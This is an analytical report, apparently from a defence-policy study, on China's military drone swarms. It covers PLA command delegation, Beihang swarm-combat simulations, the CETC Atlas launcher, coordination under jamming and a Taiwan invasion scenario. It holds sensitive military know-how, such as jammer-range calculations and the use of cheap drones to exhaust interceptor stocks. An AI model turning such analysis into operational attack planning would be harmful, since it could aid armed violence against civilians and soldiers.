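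The vacancies extend well below the commission. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have temporary ones. Acting commanders who hope to keep their jobs have little reason to experiment.

The purges have mostly hit generals, though, while front-line delegation concerns captains and majors. Investigators are unlikely to pursue a junior officer for attacking the wrong target, but frightened superiors may insist on approving all their subordinates' decisions. Some scholars expect the disruption to pass, and Tang found that in June 2026, after the worst of the purges at the top, PLA Daily was still calling for front-line commanders to make their own tactical decisions.

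Fear also gives officers a reason to hide failures, which makes it harder to learn from exercises. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows about the problem. A system like Delta would help a little, because a video of a missed attack is harder to falsify than a written report.

### Rubicon as a model

On 12 March 2026 PLA Daily published several commentaries on foreign drone forces. One called the development of such forces an "inevitable trend". Another praised Rubicon, the Russian drone centre whose units hunt Ukrainian drone crews, for its successes in battle and for the "cyclical interaction" between front-line units and the people who decide what Russia develops next. This interaction should let crews quickly tell designers why a drone failed.

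The Institute for the Study of War takes these commentaries as a sign that the PLA is considering a similar organisation. That may be right, but articles about a foreign trend don't show that the PLA has ordered the creation of a new force.

The Rubicon commentary left out the centre's use of cheap, disposable drones. This is a serious omission, because cheap drones make the rapid exchange between soldiers and designers possible. A unit that can afford to lose hundreds of drones quickly learns which radios and cameras fail. If the PLA copied Rubicon's organisation but gave it only a few expensive aircraft, its crews would fly more cautiously and learn less.

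A separate force could also leave ordinary brigades with few drones of their own. Ukraine has avoided this by putting drone teams in battalions and brigades as well as in its separate drone branch, as Wang Dongyang noted in PLA Daily in November. The separate branch is easier for a centralised army to copy, because headquarters can choose its officers and control its missions. Putting drone teams in every battalion would require much more delegation.

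### Will the Party delegate?

RAND's researchers describe three possible futures. In the first, Beijing decides that central command won't survive a modern war and trusts its officers with more authority. The PLA would become faster and harder to paralyse, and American attacks on its command system would work less well. In the second, senior leaders support delegation but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Some units would perform well and others would exceed their authority, which could be dangerous in a crisis. In the third, political control takes priority over delegation and decisions stay slow.

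Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete, which sounds most like the second future. Others are more doubtful. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes a strict system in which Xi encourages new technology but not creative thinking that might depart from Party guidelines. SWP finds that Xi's centralisation of power conflicts with the PLA's own doctrine. The American analysts mentioned by DroneXL also doubt that the Party will let officers make their own decisions.

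The best evidence against the sceptics is that PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, is publishing the argument. Lim points out that nothing appears there without institutional approval, and four articles in under four months suggest that somebody senior wants officers to consider the idea. But because the articles need approval, they are a poor guide to what officers think, and leaders can still punish officers for showing the initiative the newspaper encourages.

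At least one PLA unit, an artillery unit of the 121st Air Assault Brigade, has skipped the usual request for fire in an exercise. This shows that the PLA can shorten the chain of command when a mistake leads at worst to a poor evaluation. Regulations specifying what a company may attack without asking would be stronger evidence. Since the PLA usually takes a year or more to turn a lesson into training or equipment, the 2026 series may not have visible results before the second half of 2027.

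### Swarms as a substitute for trust

AI might seem to let the PLA act quickly without trusting junior officers. Bresnick and two colleagues argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command. They suggested that the leadership may use AI decision-support systems, which sort information and propose options to a commander, to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

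It is reasonable to infer that this argument also applies to swarms. A senior commander could set the area, the permitted targets and the time limit, and the drones would divide up the work themselves, making hundreds of quick decisions under that one set of rules. Delta instead relies on many junior people, such as the duty officer who passed on the target after the first drone missed. Because the Party worries about loyalty, it may consider software safer than the judgement of many junior officers.

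PLA Daily has taken a different position in public. Lim searched its articles from 2018 to mid-2026 and found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. Articles insisting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. These are keyword counts, and coverage of AI grew almost as fast, so they show a consistent position more than a growing concern. Using a drone swarm could also be consistent with that position if the human with the final say were a general far from the front.

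The Party would still need to delegate if it used drone swarms. If the drones needed approval for each attack, they would lose much of their speed and depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. Without that requirement, the Party would be trusting software to recognise targets correctly in conditions its programmers might not have foreseen, and trusting the officers who tested the software to report its failures honestly.

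The PLA was working on swarms well before the recent purges, and the United States and Ukraine want them too, so distrust of officers can't be the main explanation for China's interest. Wang describes Ukraine's next goal as having a few operators direct many drones, which would help any army that is short of pilots. At most, central control may lead the PLA to prefer swarms to the other way of gaining speed, which is to let junior officers decide.

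## The Atlas swarm launcher and the hawk-and-dove simulation

Directing a hundred drones with one order requires software that turns the order into a separate flight for each drone. Chinese engineers have published many ideas for such software, and state television has shown a launcher that could use it.

### Hawks and doves

Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing studied how hawks choose their prey and used what they learned to simulate a fight between two groups of drones. The defending drones, or hawks, looked for the most vulnerable enemy aircraft and destroyed it, while the attacking drones, or doves, dodged like pigeons. With five drones on each side, the hawks destroyed all five doves in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent in April 2024, according to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons*, which summarises Chin's article. Beihang has strong ties to the Chinese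 military, as DroneXL (2026) notes.

A hawk can't catch a whole flock, so it does best to chase the bird it is most likely to catch. In a swarm, a drone might be vulnerable because it is slow, nearby or far from its companions. Destroying such drones first reduces the enemy's numbers quickly, and each kill frees a hawk to help against the remaining doves.

An older hawk-and-dove patent from Beihang University, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), simulates 50 blue drones searching for and attacking a red base while 50 red drones try to intercept them. The program scores every combination of a red tactic and a blue one in a table called a payoff matrix. It then uses the matrix to calculate a mixed strategy, which is how often each side should use each tactic so that the other can't gain by guessing its next move.

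Suppose the attackers can approach the base from the left or the right, and the defenders can cover only one side. If the defenders guess correctly, they stop 90 percent of attacks on the left but only 60 percent on the right, where trees block their view. If they guess wrong, they stop 30 percent. Their best plan is to choose at random, covering the left a third of the time and the right two-thirds. They then stop half of all attacks, whichever side the attackers choose. If they always covered the left, where they do best, the attackers would come from the right and lose only 30 percent.

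He, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making*, used a "situation function", in effect a score for how favourable a position is, to decide which drones attack and which defend. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), by researchers at Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory, comes closest to the contest that Chin described. Its defenders pursue like hawks, and its attackers behave like a flock of pigeons flying home. The simulated drones move and rotate much as real aircraft do, so they can't change direction instantly. Each one makes its own decisions without waiting for a central computer. The researchers report that their hawks won more often and made more captures than drones using rival methods.

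Press accounts say the engineers "trained" the drones, which suggests the drones learned from thousands of practice fights. The older Beihang work relies more on rules that engineers wrote after studying birds, combined with the game-theory calculation. The 2024 version may have used more learning. Either way, the same team designed both the hawks and the doves, so the hawks' victory is weak evidence of how they would do against a real enemy. An opponent who knew that the hawks went for the most vulnerable aircraft could send in a few slow, cheap decoys for them to chase.

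The 5.3-second time is not very informative either. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in 5.3 seconds. Unless the simulated drones were extremely fast, the two sides must have started close together, with the hard work of finding the enemy already done.

*A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* divides a swarm battle into four jobs: assessing the situation, inferring what the enemy intends, planning tasks and choosing manoeuvres. A simulation can make the first job trivial by giving every drone the exact position of all the others. Real drones have to work out those positions from shaky video and late radio messages, and some of what they see will be wrong. A five-against-five simulation also leaves out most of the crowding, collisions and confusion of a large battle.

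Getting reliable information to each drone is much harder than doing the calculations, which are probably not the main obstacle. There are 120 ways to assign five hawks to five doves, one each, and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to assign 50 to 50, but good algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all. Beihang simulated its fight of 50 against 50 on a computer with an ordinary Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory.

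Turning animal behaviour into working engineering is also difficult, as the Chinese review *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* acknowledges. A programmer who copies the rules of a pigeon flock still has to give the drones substitutes for the eyes, reflexes and sense of neighbours that pigeons evolved over millions of years.

Newer Chinese simulations try to include some of these problems. In May 2026 a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University published an algorithm that is supposed to let a swarm keep hunting when an enemy jams its radios and blinds its cameras. DroneXL (2026) reports that the swarm killed 100 percent of its targets in simulation, but the site is very sceptical of that figure. A perfect score often means the test was too easy to show where a method fails.

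### 930 patent filings against 60

Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and universities with military ties have published at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence since 2022, according to Chin's article, as quoted in *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare*. The United States had 60 such filings over the same period, 10 of them by Chinese entities. BGR attributes all 60 to US engineers, which overstates the American total.

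The ratio of more than 15 to one probably reflects a large Chinese research effort, but it is a poor measure of who has the better swarms because the two countries use patents differently. Chinese universities have long treated patents as a measure of academic success, and local governments have subsidised them. American defence companies often prefer to keep military software secret, because a patent would reveal how it works to rivals. The US government can also order an inventor to keep a sensitive application secret.

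One line of research can also produce several patent filings. Beihang had a hawk-and-dove patent application published more than three years before the one Chin described.

Contracts would be better evidence, because a buyer has to pay for them. CSET has studied the PLA's suppliers using 2,857 award notices, published in 2023 and 2024, for Chinese AI-related defence contracts. Those notices cover military AI in general, so the total can't be compared with the 930 swarm filings.

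The patent count also can't show whether the war in Ukraine increased Chinese interest in swarms, because Chin's figure starts in 2022, the year of the invasion, with no earlier period for comparison. The PLA's interest goes back further. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre, found that an applicant with PLA ties first sought a swarm patent in 2009.

### Atlas and its predecessors

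On 25 March 2026 Chinese state television showed a complete demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system built by CETC. Atlas has three kinds of vehicle: a launcher called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Each launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one operator can control up to 96, the load of two launchers, according to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026). CCTV+ is the state broadcaster's video service, so these figures are state-media claims. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) repeats them from another state outlet, Global Times.

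A commander can choose which drones go first. Scouts might lead if nobody knows where the target is, or jamming drones might fly ahead of the attack drones to disrupt the defences. Some drones can carry radio relays. The drones come in several sizes, and the smallest is a cheap 10-kilogram model called the "small bee".

A Chinese film about Atlas, transcribed in FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, shows how the drones are supposed to divide the work among three groups. One contains an area from above, another searches and circles in the middle, and the third waits below in reserve to replace any drones the enemy destroys. If the drones do this without an operator's help, Atlas is a real swarm and not just a fast way to launch many drones.

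The launcher releases one drone every three seconds to keep them from colliding, so the last of 48 leaves 2 minutes and 21 seconds after the first. At 100 kilometres an hour, the first drone could be almost four kilometres away by then. For the whole group to arrive together, the early drones have to circle while they wait, which drains their batteries. Two launchers working together could put 96 drones in the air in the same time.

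In the demonstration, CETC set up three similar-looking targets on a test range, one of them a command vehicle. The system picked out the command vehicle, and a drone hit it. As Army Recognition argues, this was more useful than displaying a launcher at an air show, because it combined the search, the launch and the strike. But a random choice among three targets would be right a third of the time, and a single drone with good image-recognition software could also have made the attack. CCTV+ does not mention any jamming, moving targets or defenders, or say how many attempts the film-makers needed.

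CCTV had made a larger claim two months earlier, in a programme about a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It said one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at once from several vehicles, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). At 48 drones per vehicle, that would take five vehicles. Rediff's account doesn't make clear whether 200 drones flew in the test or 200 was the system's stated limit.

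"Control" must mean that the operator gives the whole group a task and monitors its progress, rather than flying each drone or approving each attack. If an operator spent ten seconds checking each of 200 targets, the last drone would wait more than half an hour for permission. The footage fits this interpretation, as it shows researchers following the status of many drones on a screen while the drones switched between scouting, distraction and attack.

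China is also developing the Jiutian, a large uncrewed aircraft that carries smaller drones. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* cites Chinese sources saying that it can coordinate 100 of them. A carrier could bring short-range drones close to targets beyond their battery range. It would also be an obvious target, since a single missile that hit it before it released the drones would destroy the carrier and every drone on board.

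Most of these numbers are close to ones that China had published before Russia's full-scale invasion:

| Date | System | Claim | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CETC launch truck | 48 drones per truck | Ditter |
| May 2021 | CETC launcher | Up to 200 drones | Ditter |
| December 2025 | Jiutian carrier | Coordinates 100 drones | *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* |
| January 2026 | National University of Defense Technology test | More than 200 drones per operator, from several vehicles | Rediff |
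| March 2026 | Atlas | 48 drones per launcher, 96 per operator | CCTV+ |

The 2020 test also included air launches from a helicopter. Ditter cites a report in which a Nanjing research institute said the drones had changed formation in flight, watched the ground and made precision strikes. The institute called this the first practical test of a fixed-wing swarm for surveillance and precision strikes. Wang Mingliang, a PLA air force colonel and professor, called the May 2021 test a very important step towards a "true swarm", evidently thinking that China did not yet have one.

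So the size of the launchers and the basic idea did not come from the war in Ukraine. If the war changed anything in these systems, it was more likely the software for working under jamming. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, told CCTV that the university had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, and that the drones could plan their own routes and keep searching when the interference began. Xiang's remarks, as Rediff reports them, don't mention the war. The algorithm would be a sensible response to the jamming of drones in Ukraine, but any swarm designer would have had to deal with jamming eventually.

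It is also unclear whether the PLA has bought Atlas. The launcher in the film carried CETC's logo, and an engineer from a research institute explained the test. Atlas counts as announced, with a prototype shown, on the scale used earlier for attack drones.

### Coordinating under jamming

A swarm can still function after losing contact with its operator if the drones can communicate with one another. The weakness Chin identified in current swarms is that if the drones also lose contact with one another, they may all attack the same truck and leave the one beside it untouched.

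Links between neighbouring drones are harder to jam than a link to a distant pilot because the signal travels a shorter distance. If two drones are 200 metres apart and a truck-mounted jammer transmits with 1,000 times their power, the jammer's signal is stronger than theirs only within about 6.3 kilometres, because radio signals fade with the square of the distance. If the drones close up to 50 metres, the jammer's range shrinks to 1.6 kilometres. Frequency hopping can reduce that range further, while a directional antenna on the jammer can extend it. However, flying close together makes the drones an easier target for a microwave weapon.

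The amount of data is another problem. If every drone sends its position to every other drone, a group of three sends six messages per update and a group of 96 sends 9,120. Early versions of Swarmer's software in Ukraine overloaded their networks in roughly this way. Designers can have each drone send data only to its nearest neighbours. With six neighbours each, 96 drones would send 576 messages per update, but information about a lost drone or a new target would take longer to cross the swarm.

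Besides jammers, the causes of interference include sensors that give conflicting pictures of the same scene and changes in weather and terrain, according to a Chinese review by Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025). These problems affect communication, sensing and control at once, and they can make one another worse. A drone that receives a wrong position from its neighbour may steer badly even if its own camera works.

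Engineers can try to make the drones work together without radio. They can give each drone its own sector before launch, which works until something unexpected happens. Or they can have each drone watch the others through its camera and predict what they are about to do. If the drone ahead dives at the left-hand truck, the one behind should take the right-hand truck. This needs more computing power on board and software that can tell an attack from a swerve. The drone must also make judgements that a pilot would normally make, such as whether the vehicle in view is a missile launcher or a fuel lorry.

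CETC's drones may not yet be able to coordinate without communication signals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes the company's engineers as saying that "even with zero signal" the drones still know how to finish the mission together. But the narrator of the film transcribed by FindTube says only that the goal is for drones to understand their teammates' intentions without communication signals. If both are translations of the same passage, someone has probably presented an aim as an achievement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone companies make CETC's more credible, but those companies, like CETC, have products to sell.

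CETC's September 2026 article, summarised by Liang, supports the cautious reading. The company says swarms of identical drones can already recover from losses, broken communications and interference. It says mixed swarms, which combine different kinds of machine in the air, on land and at sea, still struggle where an enemy disrupts their signals. CETC lists jamming resistance among the areas that need a breakthrough, and says deep awareness of small targets against a cluttered background needs work. It also complains of overlapping projects and too much hype in the industry.

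The value of coordination depends on the price of the drones. If ten drones attack ten trucks and every drone hits its target, perfectly coordinated drones destroy all ten trucks. Drones that each pick a truck independently at random destroy an average of 6.5. Twenty uncoordinated drones would destroy 8.8 on average, and thirty would destroy 9.6. So in this simple case, good swarm software is worth more than doubling the number of drones. If the extra computer and radio on each drone cost more than two additional simple drones, the army should buy the simple drones. China's enormous drone industry lets it send more simple drones than most countries can, though swarm software would still reduce the number of pilots needed.

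### What jamming in Ukraine does and doesn't prove

The day state television showed Atlas, PLA Daily published an article that drew on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to argue that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of unmanned combat. It said that electronic warfare was limiting what drones could do in Ukraine, and that armies that steered drones by satellite risked losing them if the connection failed. The satellite warning may refer to Russia, which lost access to the Starlink satellite network on 1 February 2026 and then had trouble with its long-range drone operations. The article said AI would let drones overcome such obstacles and fight as swarms. Its timing makes it look partly like publicity for China's own programme.

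Its description of Ukraine is accurate, and jamming is a good reason to want drones that can act without a pilot, but it is a much weaker reason to want a swarm. A single drone that recognises a tank and steers itself into it needs no radio link during the attack, and a fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without AI. A swarm adds radio links between the drones, which the enemy can also jam. Justifying a swarm would require evidence that self-guided drones do enough extra damage by coordinating to outweigh the added cost and risk, and there is not yet such evidence from the war.

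The Institute for the Study of War replied in June 2026, in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, that simple, cheap drones, above all FPV drones, have dominated the fighting, and that neither army has made wide use of AI-enabled swarms. In its view, the PLA Daily writers treat the FPV drone as an imperfect, temporary technology that Chinese AI will supersede. The institute thinks the PLA is drawing this lesson because it had already invested so much money and thought in swarms and large, sophisticated drones.

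There is good evidence for the earlier investment. A 2020 PLA doctrinal text called intelligentization a "new military revolution". Since at least that year, the PLA had discussed how one command post could use AI to coordinate dozens of drones, and in 2021 it identified swarms as an area where China might overtake the United States. The interest in saturation dates back to at least 2017, when China Brief's *Swarms at War* described PLA strategists who saw swarms as a way to overwhelm the defences around valuable targets.

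Other researchers have found the same pattern outside drone warfare. In *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine*, Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, concludes that many of the war's possible lessons confirm strategies the PLA had been considering for years, such as joint operations, and warns analysts not to assume that the PLA is learning from foreign wars at all. Similarly, before the 2026 war with Iran, the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described a system that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to plan strikes. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) notes that much of this work predated the war, which then let the PLA see its ideas tested in combat.

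That is a kinder description of what the PLA is doing, but it is fair only if the test could have counted against swarms. Someone who believed in swarms in 2021 could keep that belief whatever happened in Ukraine, by taking successful drones as proof that drones matter and jammed drones as proof that they need more AI. Chinese experts who counted the Shahed as a success for swarm tactics seem to have made this kind of mistake.

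Cheung and McReynolds see the war as more influential, finding that its lessons are reshaping the PLA's planning and doctrine. They and the Institute for the Study of War may both be right, because the war seems to have added FPV drones to Chinese thinking that already included swarms.

The institute's case has weak points too. Its researchers say they looked at only some recent Chinese writing, and a few PLA Daily articles can't show what the whole army thinks. They treat Atlas as evidence of what the PLA is procuring, although the film shows a manufacturer's demonstration. The shortage of swarms in Ukraine doesn't prove that swarms are a bad idea. Ukraine is short of soldiers and would welcome a way for one operator to fly ten drones. It seems more likely that the software wasn't ready than that nobody wanted swarms.

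The institute's researchers concede that the PLA's approach "may over time prove the better one", and that China could pioneer a form of drone warfare more effective than the one in Ukraine. They say the wars don't necessarily refute the case for swarms. But they object that Chinese authors see the war as confirming it, when "the war in Ukraine has thus far shown no such thing".

The war in Ukraine has recently moved somewhat towards the drone swarms the PLA is pursuing. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported in September 2025 that AI-powered swarms had entered the battlefield, but in November 2026 a PLA researcher was still describing them as Ukraine's next step. Machine vision has advanced much further, and Russia's V2U appears to attack with no active human link. So far, jamming has pushed both armies towards smarter individual drones more than towards swarms. Some of that work will help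 swarms later, since drones must be able to recognise a target before they can coordinate an attack on it.

The Institute for the Study of War lists several signs that would show the PLA turning towards cheap drones:

- It would change what it buys, so that factories made drones on the scale seen in Ukraine.
- FPV drones would become more visible in its publications and exercises.
- It would train large numbers of FPV pilots, where it now has a fairly small, specialised drone force.
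- It would probably add FPV companies to its existing combined-arms brigades.

The reported order for almost a million attack drones would count as the first sign, but nobody has been able to confirm it. The second has begun to appear on state television and in Chinese journals. There is no public evidence of the other two yet.

The PLA could do all four and still build swarms. The institute says the two kinds of drone are compatible, and thinks it very likely that the PLA would field some cheap drones in a war. To find out whether its confidence in swarms is justified, the PLA would need to let an opposing unit jam Atlas, move the targets and shoot at the drones. CETC called in September for more realistic drills of this sort. The closest test China has shown is the National University of Defense Technology's test under interference, in which the university both supplied the swarm and reported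 the results.

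## How far the lessons fit a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The central finding of Ditter's study, published by CNA in October 2025, is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to help it invade the island, one of its hardest problems. The PLA wants to be able to use them in either a landing or a blockade. The evidence is mostly articles in Chinese journals and reports in state media, and it includes no war plans or orders for drones. Ditter describes the study's insights into Taiwan as preliminary.

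### Landing and blockade concepts

Hu Hang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology wrote the most detailed outline in Ditter's survey in 2020. They called a contested landing the most complex kind of joint operation and expected swarms to play "a pivotal role" in it, but admitted that Chinese research on swarms was still theoretical.

| Phase | What swarms would do |
|---|---|
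| Crossing | Keep watch around the fleet for long periods, deliver medicine, food and equipment |
| Landing | Report small changes in the defences, lure radars away from the main force or jam them, attack strongpoints, help hold the beachhead |
| After the landing | Clear obstacles ahead of the troops, find targets for long-range weapons, take over the most dangerous attacks, protect crewed aircraft |

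Both armies in Ukraine have since used ordinary drones as scouts, decoys and strike weapons, so much of this list doesn't require a swarm. Holding a beachhead is the most doubtful item, because Ukraine still needs infantry to hold ground and the kill zone has mostly helped the defender. Troops landing on a few predictable beaches would be much easier to find than the groups of two or three men Russia now sends forward.

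The PLA rehearsed a drone-led landing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it did not get the idea from that war. On 28 July 2021 state television showed an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army using a swarm as the "vanguard of attack" in an island-seizure exercise, reportedly for the first time. Small rotor-driven drones scouted ahead of the troops. A later article in the journal *Weapon* said that some drones carried jammers and others made suicide attacks. The broadcast didn't say how many drones took part, and flying in formation doesn't prove that they divided up targets.

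Cheung and McReynolds describe later simulations of a war in the strait. In one, the Jiutian carrier aircraft releases drone swarms that disable the enemy's radars, a wave of anti-ship missiles follows, and precision-guided weapons then support the landing. Cheung and McReynolds say only that the simulations "allegedly" showed this. They also repeat a Chinese blog post from March 2025 claiming that the Jiutian kept 200 tiny drones in formation under heavy jamming in Syria. Chinese state media reported the aircraft's maiden flight more than eight months after that post, so the Syrian test is hard to believe, and the simulation also deserves little weight.

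State television gave better evidence of interest in city fighting when it showed PLA troops playing a tabletop wargame set in Taoyuan, a city in northern Taiwan, that included teams of drones and ground robots. The game shows what officers are thinking about, but not whether the robots would work.

A 2023 article from the PLA navy's Dalian Naval Academy makes the most direct connection between Ukraine and Taiwan. It argues that the navy should apply lessons from Ukraine to a war over the island, where drones would "surely become the 'killer weapon'". It gives drones three jobs: warning ships of low-flying anti-ship missiles, watching the waters around Taiwan, and jamming radars and communications. None of these is the FPV attack that has dominated the fighting in Ukraine. All three suit larger drones with long endurance or powerful transmitters, and Hu's 2020 list already included versions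 of all three. The article seems to use the war to support an existing plan.

A blockade would need larger drones as well. In June 2024 a team led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, simulated a blockade of an unnamed island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed systems. The force relied mainly on large reconnaissance and strike drones, while smaller ones filled the gaps and cruise missiles homed in on radars. Once the force reached a certain size and variety, adding more drones or better ones did not necessarily improve the results, which weakens the case of PLA theorists who want to win by quantity. The simulation also seems to favour the attacker, because it treated reconnaissance drones above 20 kilometres as out of reach of most air defence missiles. Taiwan's Patriots can probably reach higher.

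### What the strait changes

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, more than five times as far as the longest-range fibre-optic FPV drones in common use in Ukraine can fly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 78 minutes to cross, and many FPV drones can't stay in the air for half an hour. A Shahed could cross in about 45 minutes and a CS-200 in 13.

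Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs, is an exception because Ukrainian methods would apply there with little change. It lies only a few kilometres from the Chinese city of Xiamen, so Chinese pilots could attack it from the mainland with simple FPV drones.

Weather is a bigger problem at sea than over most of the Ukrainian front. A typical camera quadcopter can handle winds of up to about 12 metres per second, and the winter monsoon in the strait often blows harder. A headwind of 40 kilometres an hour would stretch the 78-minute crossing to 130 minutes. Salt spray also corrodes motors and connectors, which is a problem mainly for drones that spend weeks on a ship before a one-way flight.

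Ships could carry short-range drones across the strait, and Ditter expects the PLA to be able to launch swarms from land, sea or air. But a ship would have to come within 20 kilometres of its target to use an FPV drone with that range. Taiwanese crews on the beach could then reach the ship with equally cheap drones, as well as with missiles. Short-range drones would therefore be most useful after the fleet had survived the most dangerous part of the crossing. A truck-mounted launcher such as Atlas might work from a ship's deck, but CETC has demonstrated Atlas only on land.

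Once ashore, the PLA would find small drones useful but hard to control. Most of Taiwan's people live in dense cities along the western plain, with high mountains to the east. Buildings and ridges block radio links and snag fibre-optic cables. A defender can prepare by placing relays on rooftops and learning the streets, while an invader has to set up its network under attack.

The length of the war is harder to predict. A landing would probably succeed or fail within weeks, but a blockade could last months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) expects a war over Taiwan to be large and "likely protracted". In a long war, China's factories would be an advantage, but only if the PLA kept a supply route open to the forces using the drones.

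### How much of the million could matter

The drones best suited to the opening of a war over Taiwan are long-range attack drones, decoys and large reconnaissance aircraft, which can all fly from the mainland. They make up a small part of China's capacity. The planned output of CS drones is 10,000 a year, or 1 percent of China's million drones.

The number of FPV drones an invasion force could use depends partly on the length of the front. Ukraine received about 8,200 a day in 2025 for a front of more than 960 kilometres, or roughly 8.5 per kilometre. At the same density, a PLA force holding a 50-kilometre front around a beachhead would use about 425 a day, or about 13,000 a month. The fighting would be far more concentrated than in Ukraine, but even at ten times the density the force would use fewer than 130,000 a month. This is a rough estimate, since nobody knows how long the front would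 be or how many pilots would get ashore.

On these assumptions, the PLA could use perhaps 125,000 small drones in the first month. Factories making a million a year would produce 82,000 in that time, and many of those would still be in Chinese warehouses or ports when the month ended. So in a short invasion, the size of China's civilian drone industry would matter less than the number of drones already on the ships. The industry would matter more if the PLA captured a port and the war moved inland.

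### Crewed forces first

Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that lessons from Ukraine often don't apply to a war with China. He points out that China has the world's largest drone industry but concentrates its military effort on crewed combat aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. Its air force is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It also has roughly 60 modern radar planes, which monitor a wide area of sky and direct other aircraft. The US Air Force has 16 serviceable ones, all old.

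Bronk thinks drones have succeeded in Ukraine because neither side controls the air, artillery ammunition has run short, and both armies lost much of their armour early on. Even there, he considers Russia's 500 to 3,000 kilogram glide bombs a greater threat to dug-in troops than small drones. In a war, the United States and China would fight mainly in the air and at sea. Small drones can't intercept a jet at high altitude or stop a ballistic missile, and most can't reach the battle.

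China's purchases support this argument, but spending is a poor measure of how much the PLA values cheap drones. At $500 each, 100,000 FPV drones would cost $50 million, less than one modern fighter, so the PLA could buy all the small drones it could use on a beachhead without giving up a squadron.

Singer and Van Oudenaren had argued the opposite six months earlier, predicting that China would use drones over Taiwan on a scale "unseen in human history". The two positions can be reconciled, because cheap drones can make expensive forces more effective. Suppose Taiwan has 1,000 interceptor missiles that never miss. If China fires 800 missiles, Taiwan can stop them all. But if 600 cheap drones arrive first and Taiwan fires one interceptor at each, it has 400 left and half the Chinese missiles get through. China's 200 or more converted J-6 fighters near the strait could use up interceptors in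 the same way.

This works only if Taiwan fires its best missiles at drones instead of relying, as Ukraine does, on cheaper defences. Slow drones also give warning. If China wanted surprise, it would have to fire its missiles first, or time them to arrive with drones launched much earlier.

Bronk accepts that attack drones, decoys and airborne jammers could still perform "vital roles" in a larger strike. He doubts that they would be cheap, because the range and performance required would push the price to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the data links and processors for swarming would add more. His objection is strong for American forces flying from Guam, some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. War on the Rocks similarly argues that the drones American forces need to win "are not the drones of Ukraine". The objection is much weaker for China, whose launch sites are at most a few hundred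 kilometres from Taiwan's air bases, a distance that a drone with a Shahed's range and price can cover. Bronk's case against relying on drones is therefore more useful as advice to Washington than as a prediction of what Beijing will do.

AEI, an American think tank, agrees that a war between the United States and China would not look like the one in Ukraine, but warns against dismissing Ukraine's lessons for that reason.

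### Taiwan's drones

Small drones may be more useful to Taiwan than to China, because an invading force would have to come within their range. Bronk thinks that hundreds of thousands or even millions of them could greatly help Taiwan repel a beach landing. In July 2026 an American diplomat urged the island to build a "hornet's nest" of drones (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*).

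Taiwan made roughly 10,000 drones in 2024 and more than 120,000 in 2025, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026). Most were exported. Focus Taiwan's *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026) reports that exports reached 191,373 drones in the first half of 2026 and that part of the European demand depends on the war in Ukraine.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the official estimate of capacity. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan targets 100,000 monthly drone output, export growth* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an economic official put capacity at about 15,000 drones a month and expected more than 100,000 by 2030. Exports alone averaged almost 32,000 a month in the first half of the year. Capacity may have grown very quickly, or the official may have left out the simplest models. The second explanation fits the low price of the drones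 exported in 2025, about $760 each. StrategyPage's *Taiwan a Major Drone Producer* reports an earlier target of 180,000 drones a year by 2028, which Taiwan has already reached by the official's estimate.

Taiwan's military has been slower to buy drones. The defence ministry planned to buy almost 50,000 commercial drones in 2026, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. The Cabinet then proposed a special budget of NT$210 billion ($6.6 billion) for 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats by the end of 2031. The opposition, which controls the legislature, rejected it. On 27 August lawmakers voted 60 to 50 for a different act, which in principle provides NT$40 billion ($1.26 billion) a year for six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The act covers the same kinds of drone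 but sets no quantities (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*).

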